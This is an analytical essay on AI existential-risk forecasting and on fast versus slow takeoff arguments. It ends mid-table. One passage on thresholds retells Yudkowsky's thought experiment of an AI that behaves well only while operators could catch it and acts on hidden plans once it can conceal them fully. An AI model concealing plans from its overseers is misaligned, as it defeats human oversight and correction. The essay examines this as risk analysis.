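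*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants had months to argue and earned rewards for persuading others, yet neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. In a smaller follow-up study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

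Changing the wording of the question had a much larger effect than months of argument. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction through AI was 2%. It later gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so if there is one right answer, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 700. titotal, who quotes the result, thinks the first numbers people see pull their answers up or down. The result is a reason to put little weight on the public's 2%, but it doesn't show that the experts' and superforecasters' numbers are equally sensitive to wording, because those groups did not take the second survey.

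titotal also describes a mistake that looks like modesty. Asked about a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes says 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Not knowing much about an event is no reason to think it has a 1-in-20 chance.

### Can a track record expose an inflated estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who can't explain their probability for a rare danger can't simply point to their track record, because even a superb record can hide a habit of exaggerating such dangers. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is better by construction, but Narayanan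 and Kapoor estimate that detecting this would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of this kind is "empirically undetectable".

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

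F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%. An event with a true probability of 0.5% usually doesn't happen, and F then scores about 0.005 better than G under the logarithmic score. One time in 200 it does happen, and F scores 0.69 worse. On average, F scores about 0.0015 better on such an event. Over all questions, F's average advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, where ε is G's floor of 0.01. Under the Brier score, it is ε³/3, or 0.00000033.

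Chance affects scores far more than differences this small. The variance of F's score on a single question is 1/4 under the logarithmic rule and 7/180, about 0.039, under the Brier rule. The essay's footnote uses 0.1 for both and drops the constants, leaving 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion). When F and G each answer *n* separate questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is √(2 × variance / *n*). F needs an expected lead of 1.645 of these standard deviations to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, which requires about 2.1 billion questions each under the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion under the Brier score. So on their own setup, Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated the number of questions needed under the logarithmic score by a factor of about 20.

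But the setup is odd because F and G answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from one of them drawing luckier questions than the other. An evaluator could give both the same list. F and G would then tie on 99% of it, and only the variance of the gap between their scores would matter. That variance is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 under the Brier rule.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
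|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions each, on separate lists | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Questions on one shared list | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Of those, questions with a true chance below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The evaluator doesn't need the other 99% of the list either, because G picks out the useful questions herself by answering exactly 1%. About 1,000 of them are enough. G's answers imply that roughly ten of those events will happen, when on average only five do. (With so few events the bell-curve approximation is slightly off, and an exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400.)

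Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. Suppose the first says 1% about each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. A few hundred questions about dam failures, bank collapses and volcanic eruptions could therefore reveal a forecaster who treats every remote danger as a 1% risk, contrary to the claim that nobody could detect this.

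This test doesn't justify the 3% or 0.38% estimates. Extinction is a single event that no one could score afterwards, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on a thousand dams and volcanoes might still be hopeless on AI. The test also requires largely independent events, so a thousand questions about AI wouldn't qualify, because one surprise about the pace of progress would change many of the answers together. Very small probabilities are still impractical to test, since ruling out a 1-in-100,000 risk with the same confidence would take about 300,000 uneventful cases. The test could show that a forecaster generally exaggerates, which would be a reason to distrust her figure for AI, but passing it wouldn't show that the figure was right. It also leaves the reference class problem unsolved, which is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

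They also argue that scoring rules lead forecasters to report higher probabilities, because the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. A forecaster who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 3.4%. But that is also the probability she should use when betting. It looks inflated only next to the median of her three estimates, 0.1%.

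### What numbers are good for, and who bears the burden

Professional forecasters reply that anyone with a view on AI policy already relies on some estimate of the risk, and that words like "remote" only conceal it. They add that changes in an estimate can be useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. No good reference class existed for that war either, but forecasters could watch troop movements and had an answer within months. Nobody has found an equivalent for extinction through AI, although the follow-up study's participants did look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds.

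Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose a contradiction. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction through AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help attackers shut down the US power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her estimate. If she had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that a big cyberattack would worry her more, nobody would notice the mistake. Using numbers therefore helps people reason consistently, though consistent guesses can still be badly wrong.

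The most awkward reply for Narayanan and Kapoor came from another reader of their essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is tiny. Nor can anyone be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

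In a footnote, they answer that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people citing high estimates, because those are the people who want to limit others' freedom. They accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk but leave those reasons out of the essay. The burden-of-proof principle concerns what governments may do and has no bearing on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks that building the technology also endangers people who never agreed to it will put the burden elsewhere. The unreliability argument alone rules out every estimate, the 0.38% as well as the 12%.

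### How checkable forecasts about AI have done

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, where the outcome is clear and forecasters can build up a record. Narayanan co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a panel of 339 experts who regularly answer questions about AI. Most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

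So far, such forecasts have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, that had answers by 2025. Four of these concerned AI performance.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
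|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups greatly overestimated how much the price of green hydrogen would fall and how much carbon would be captured, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

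The institute's newer panel has repeated the mistake. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2030 was therefore far too cautious, although the jump was smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved one each but three different ones in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved.

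In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had moved about twice as far as the experts.

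Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, though mathematicians may need years to validate the solution. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He was defending an earlier article that critics had called hype, so he had some interest in the result, but he also lists his misses. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP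 or employment by now.

The main counterexample comes from people who already expected fast progress. Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom thought AI would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

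So expert forecasts of benchmarks should be adjusted upward, but it's unclear by how much or for how long. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) sets out two explanations from researchers in the field. The first is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the many misses may be one miss counted many times, and future forecasts might err in the other direction. The second is that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting a little may not suit AI, where reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws has worked better. Todd's account of his own errors fits the second explanation. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

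### Does skill at milestones carry over?

Accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction. Agreement among them might have been some evidence about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation, though with so few questions it could have missed a modest one. Epoch AI's survey had a similar result for timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting 2025.

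Skeptics who underestimated AI have not necessarily underestimated the danger. An extinction estimate depends on the probability that people build AI powerful enough to cause extinction and the probability that it does so if they build it. Milestone forecasts bear mainly on the first. In the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Raising 80% to 100% would multiply an extinction estimate by only 1.25, whereas the estimates of the worried and skeptical groups in the follow-up study differed by a factor of more than 150. The panel and the follow-up study involved different people answering different questions, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from the second probability, on which nobody has a track record. Faster progress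 could still increase that probability by leaving less time to prepare.

AI forecasters may make some of this easier to study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems now probably match the best humans on ordinary questions. Software can answer a hundred thousand questions, which no human panel will do, so the test for exaggerated tail risks becomes practical wherever enough independent outcomes exist. But these systems, like the human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. The institute had also found, about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about them, that they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. One such question is how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligent AI.

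## Fast and slow takeoff: the arguments and the history each side cites

Whether people could control superintelligent AI depends partly on how long they would have to learn. If AI takes twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it, people can make mistakes, notice them and change the rules, which they couldn't do if it took a weekend. Writers on both sides argue from a few past events, such as the evolution of the human brain and the spread of electric motors. They also use "fast" and "slow" in conflicting ways.

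### What "slow" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over a four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins.

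Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, while Christiano defines it by what happens to the economy beforehand. Suppose AI that falls short of human ability pushes economic growth to 25% a year for a decade, and then one system goes from human level to superintelligence in three days. This takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

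Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how abrupt this could feel. In its example, AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table works through the example, with human output starting at 100 and growing by 3% a year.

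| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before the first one-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet growth in year 1 is about the same as world growth in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, and four years later the economy is doubling annually. The researcher Tom Davidson's forecast is similar. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years.

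Christiano's test can be extended to longer periods by checking whether world output has ever doubled in *n* years without having doubled earlier in 4*n* years or fewer. Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, probably without having doubled earlier in 24,000 years or fewer. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, so by this standard it was a slow takeoff. The ancient figures are rough reconstructions with gaps of a thousand years or more, so they support little beyond the conclusion that a fast takeoff would be extremely unusual.

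### The case for a fast takeoff

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines. The argument is hard to fault in principle, but it doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the speed of AI takeoff in a series of blog posts in late 2008. They used "foom" for the possibility that a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from obscurity to overwhelming power this way, but Hanson thought that very unlikely. Their book of these posts also includes a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

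Yudkowsky's case starts from the premise that an AI, unlike a person, could read its own code, run an altered copy of itself and keep whichever version thinks better. Nobody had observed an AI doing this when he wrote, so this too was an argument from principle. It shows that a loop of self-improvement is possible, but not that the loop would speed up. That would happen only if each round of improvement helped the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

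In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence about those returns in human evolution, Moore's law and the record of chess programs. His most original argument is the one from evolution. A bigger brain burns more energy and makes birth more dangerous, yet the brains of human ancestors kept growing. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because better wiring made better use of it. The inference is reasonable, and this history suggests that minds can keep improving for a long time without sharply diminishing returns. But early humans weren't redesigning their own brains, so it gives no example of a mind speeding up its own improvement.

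Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's main essay passage by passage. In it, he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He concludes that a small change in design can add a very wide range of abilities at once. His example from computing is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

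AlphaGo Zero, its successor, became a bigger part of the argument. In 2017 DeepMind reported that it had learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and that after three days of training it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. Yudkowsky counted this in favor of his side, since a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge within days. Hanson replied that a simple design might be enough for one narrow task but not for general intelligence. Go also has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, all of which AI research lacks. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that AI can quickly surpass human ability in some fields, but it provides very little evidence about self-improvement, mainly because the program improved only at playing Go while people at DeepMind improved the learning method.

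Yudkowsky also argues that smooth progress can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. The first nuclear reactor was built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. Its precursor was the same pile of material an hour earlier, which could almost sustain a chain reaction but produced hardly any power. He thinks concealment could work similarly. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but an AI that can hide all of its plans has reason to act on them. An increase of a few percentage points in the ability to hide plans could therefore change the AI's behavior completely. The AI example is a thought experiment, but the reactor does show that the prospect of a slightly worse version coming first offers little comfort if that version does nothing.

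### Hanson and Christiano on gradual progress

Hanson argued mainly from economic history. New methods usually arrive as many small improvements from different places, and competitors copy or buy them. A project with a good idea gains on its rivals but still depends on the rest of the world for parts, tools and most other ideas. He therefore saw no reason to expect one AI project to outgrow everyone else combined.

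Although he was the best-known opponent of a fast takeoff in that debate, he did expect the economy as a whole to speed up. He rejected the idea that the speedup would start in one place. By his estimates, output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years when they farmed and about every 15 years after industrialization. He thought another change of this kind could cut the doubling time to weeks or months, which is faster growth than most people today would find believable.

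The best-known statement of the gradual view is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). It argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on growth and military power as the more intelligent one. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post, says the disagreement is mostly about what the world will look like before powerful AI exists. Christiano expects weaker systems to have changed it radically by then.

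The claim that a worse version comes first is close to a truism about engineering. Most of the dispute is about whether a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky calls this a "massively invalid reasoning step" and gives Amazon as an example. He doubts that an earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. The example is weaker than it sounds, because market value is a poor measure of usefulness. A slightly worse online shop can deliver books almost as well as Amazon and still fail because customers choose the best one. The example works better for military power, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

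Christiano knew that the jump from chimps to humans looked like a counterexample, but he gives a theoretical argument for why it doesn't apply to AI. Evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so technological ability appeared as a side effect and could appear suddenly. AI developers, he argues, select for usefulness at every stage. If a small change made AI much more useful, they would probably find part of the gain early, so usefulness should increase more smoothly than it did between chimps and humans.

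In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that the observation is still evidence about the space of possible designs. Evolution adds a modest number of genes, he argues, so there must be a way to get from a chimp's narrow abilities to a human's broad ones with few additions, whatever evolution was selecting for. He concedes that systems like GPT-3, which learn shallow patterns from huge amounts of text, may follow a more gradual path.

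Developments since that exchange support Christiano on this narrower point. Companies have sold each generation of language models, including ones much worse than today's, and their revenue grew as the models improved. A model that was a little worse than the best was usually only a little less useful. But people directed the research behind all of these models, and Yudkowsky expects the break from gradual progress to come when AI takes over the research.

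### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower change than Christiano does, based on how slowly earlier technologies spread. Their *AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and experience from the later stages feeds back into research.

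Electricity is the standard example. Customers could buy electric power from 1882, and engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s. According to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, electricity supplied only 5% of all power in 1900, 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine describes the same pattern for steam and computing and predicts that AI will also need new ways of working.

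This is solid evidence about how quickly factories adopt a power source, but AI companies can take up new tools much faster. A better precedent for AI that does AI research would be a technology that sped up research. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who writes that several major inventions over the past 150 years automated some of the tasks involved in producing new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments. None of them set off an explosion in growth, and American income per person kept rising at about 2% a year. But all of those inventions left most of the thinking to people, so the record shows that automating part of research is compatible with steady growth, not what happens when machines do all of it.

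In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI. A better design can't speed up a clinical trial or make a hospital change its procedures. They therefore see no need to predict how quickly AI's abilities will grow, and they tell readers not to change their minds about the theory because a new model disappoints or impresses. Their position is consistent, but it means that most news about AI can't count as evidence for or against the theory. Evidence about adoption can, and the theory would be wrong if hospitals and courts reorganized around AI in two years.

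In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI therefore belongs in the same class as electricity. oliviahelens argues that a technology that ends up doing its own research would also look ordinary while people were still learning to use it.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of the evidence about adoption. He points out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". Narayanan and Kapoor think such delays protect people, because power over the world comes through adoption. Yudkowsky thinks the delays hide the danger, because he expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it can act without anyone's permission. More data on slow adoption won't settle this disagreement.

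### How often does technology jump?

Both sides make claims about how technology usually progresses, and AI Impacts tried to count how often progress has been sudden. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress, some from readers who responded to a bounty offer. The researchers then picked measures with usable historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

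The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine brought it to 800. At the old rate, that rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The group called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

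The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused those 14.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
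| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
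| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines the events one at a time, and many mattered less than one would expect from the numbers. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired small shells 75 miles but was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds.

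The ship also shows that the size of a jump depends on the curve used to measure it. If ships were growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 400 years early. But British warships had been growing along an ever steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep to that curve, and by many measures forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

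Other cases support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aircraft improved steadily from 1903, but none could cross an ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were far faster than ships, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day in 1919. Grace notes that someone who had followed the trend in rockets could have predicted the similar jump of 1957. AI that improves steadily at research might likewise have little effect until it can finish a project unaided.

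Some of the results favor Christiano. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six that came closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, averaged 0.3 and had no large jumps. This would make sense if progress is smoother when people work to improve what they care about, but six trends are very few, and Grace leaves the role of effort as an open question. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes of pace. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a warning of more fast progress, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

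Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so steadily that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. Image recognition shows that a turning point for a whole field can look minor on the measure people are tracking. The 2012 program AlexNet led much of that field to switch to neural networks, but its error rate was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years.

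The study's main weakness is that the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have a large, robust jump. About 32% of the trends had one, and AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* makes a separate estimate from 50 technologies. It judges that 12 had big jumps and assumes that closer study would confirm a third of those. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which it says might still be too high. Old data add noise, since a trend measured once a century will sometimes appear to jump. AI also has hundreds of benchmarks, so a few will jump even if jumps are rare.

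A takeoff can also be fast without a jump. AI could go far beyond human ability in a year along a smooth exponential curve, and AI Impacts' method would record nothing unusual if AI had been improving at that rate all along. Its count is relevant to whether one invention might suddenly put somebody far ahead, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, but much less relevant to whether progress will keep accelerating.

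### Precedent against mechanism

The slow-takeoff accounts have many more precedents, but these support them only to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons to treat human-level AI as an exception, including the evolution of humans, and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". A reader who agrees should expect gradual change, though even a 5 or 10% chance of sudden change would be large for an event this dangerous.

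The fast accounts rest on a mechanism with few past instances, but the history of explosives shows that this doesn't rule them out. By Grace's figures, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and then the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful as anything before them. A forecaster in 1935 who relied on this history would have given such a bomb almost no chance. A nuclear chain reaction was still unprecedented in 1939, but by then physicists had better evidence to go on. They had found by measurement that a uranium atom releases more than two neutrons on average when it splits, enough in principle for each split to cause more than one other.

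Good and Yudkowsky had no such number. The equivalent for AI would be how much each generation speeds up work on the next, compared with how much harder that work becomes. Yudkowsky recognized the problem in 2013 and proposed that each side write out its curve for returns on investment and say which historical observations would refute it. Without that, the precedents deserve more weight than the mechanism, because people have at least observed them. That weighting could change quickly if the first estimates of AI's effect on AI research, such as METR's at Anthropic, hold up.

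### What each side expected to happen first

Some of the predictions concern the years before takeoff, and a few of those years have now passed.

| Prediction | Who made it | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output stays on trend until AI abruptly ends it | Yudkowsky | On trend so far, as the slow accounts also allow |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Neither has happened |
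| AI is causing upheaval and alarm before it is incredibly powerful | Christiano | Partly true |
| No single project pulls far ahead of the rest | Hanson | True so far |
| The first human-level AI will be copies of human brains | Hanson | Very unlikely now |
| The world of 2027 looks much like that of 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Open, and hard to judge |
| AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events | Narayanan and Kapoor | Close to a tie |

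Hanson has the most uneven record. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls his views less relevant now because machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying. But his argument about distributed progress doesn't depend on brain copying, and it has held up well. AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, estimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals at two months or less. The leaders also depend on thousands of other firms for chips, power and money. An AI project that overtakes the world from a basement now looks much less plausible than it did in 2008, although one of the large companies could still pull far ahead of its rivals once AI does most of its research.

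Data on world output can't yet show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right, since both would expect ordinary growth while AI is still fairly weak. If takeoff is near, the data soon will. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030. For Christiano to be right, output would have to double over a four-year period ending by then, and so starting by January 2026. Growth could look almost normal at the start of that period, as in the table above, but should be above 20% by the third year. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence to follow soon afterwards are therefore predicting a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, unless the economy responds far more slowly than the AI improves.

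Christiano also wrote that "probably everyone is already freaking out" before AI becomes incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky answered that governments had not reacted to Covid the way people worried about catastrophes would have, and that they would not react that way to AI either. Events so far offer some support for both views. Two of Amodei's main rivals supported his call for a slowdown, but the American president did not.

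Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially when those people work in teams. This looked safe in 2025, but AI systems have probably now matched the best individual forecasters on ordinary questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. A clear AI win over teams would refute the prediction. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. An experiment that measures only changes in opinion wouldn't test this. Their prediction for 2027 is vague, and they describe their theory as "as much a prescription as a prediction", which makes it even harder to say what would prove them wrong.

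Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question on which their forecasts differed. In late 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. AI reached gold level in July 2025. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence alone. The result suggests that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, which is some support for sudden gains in ability, but both men had thought the event unlikely.

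## The feedback-loop models and the numbers they depend on

Economists have turned Good and Yudkowsky's argument into an equation. It shows how much depends on one figure, the amount that each improvement would help with the next. Good and Yudkowsky lacked that figure, and the equation doesn't supply it.

### The equation and its threshold

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. Researchers often measure it by how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, so *A* doubles when that amount halves. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

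The standard model adapts a 1995 theory of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*R* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much added effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once software is four times better, the same effort improves it half as fast.

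While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI does it, *R* rises with *A*, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. In the simplest version, effort doubles whenever software quality doubles, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes six months.

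| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
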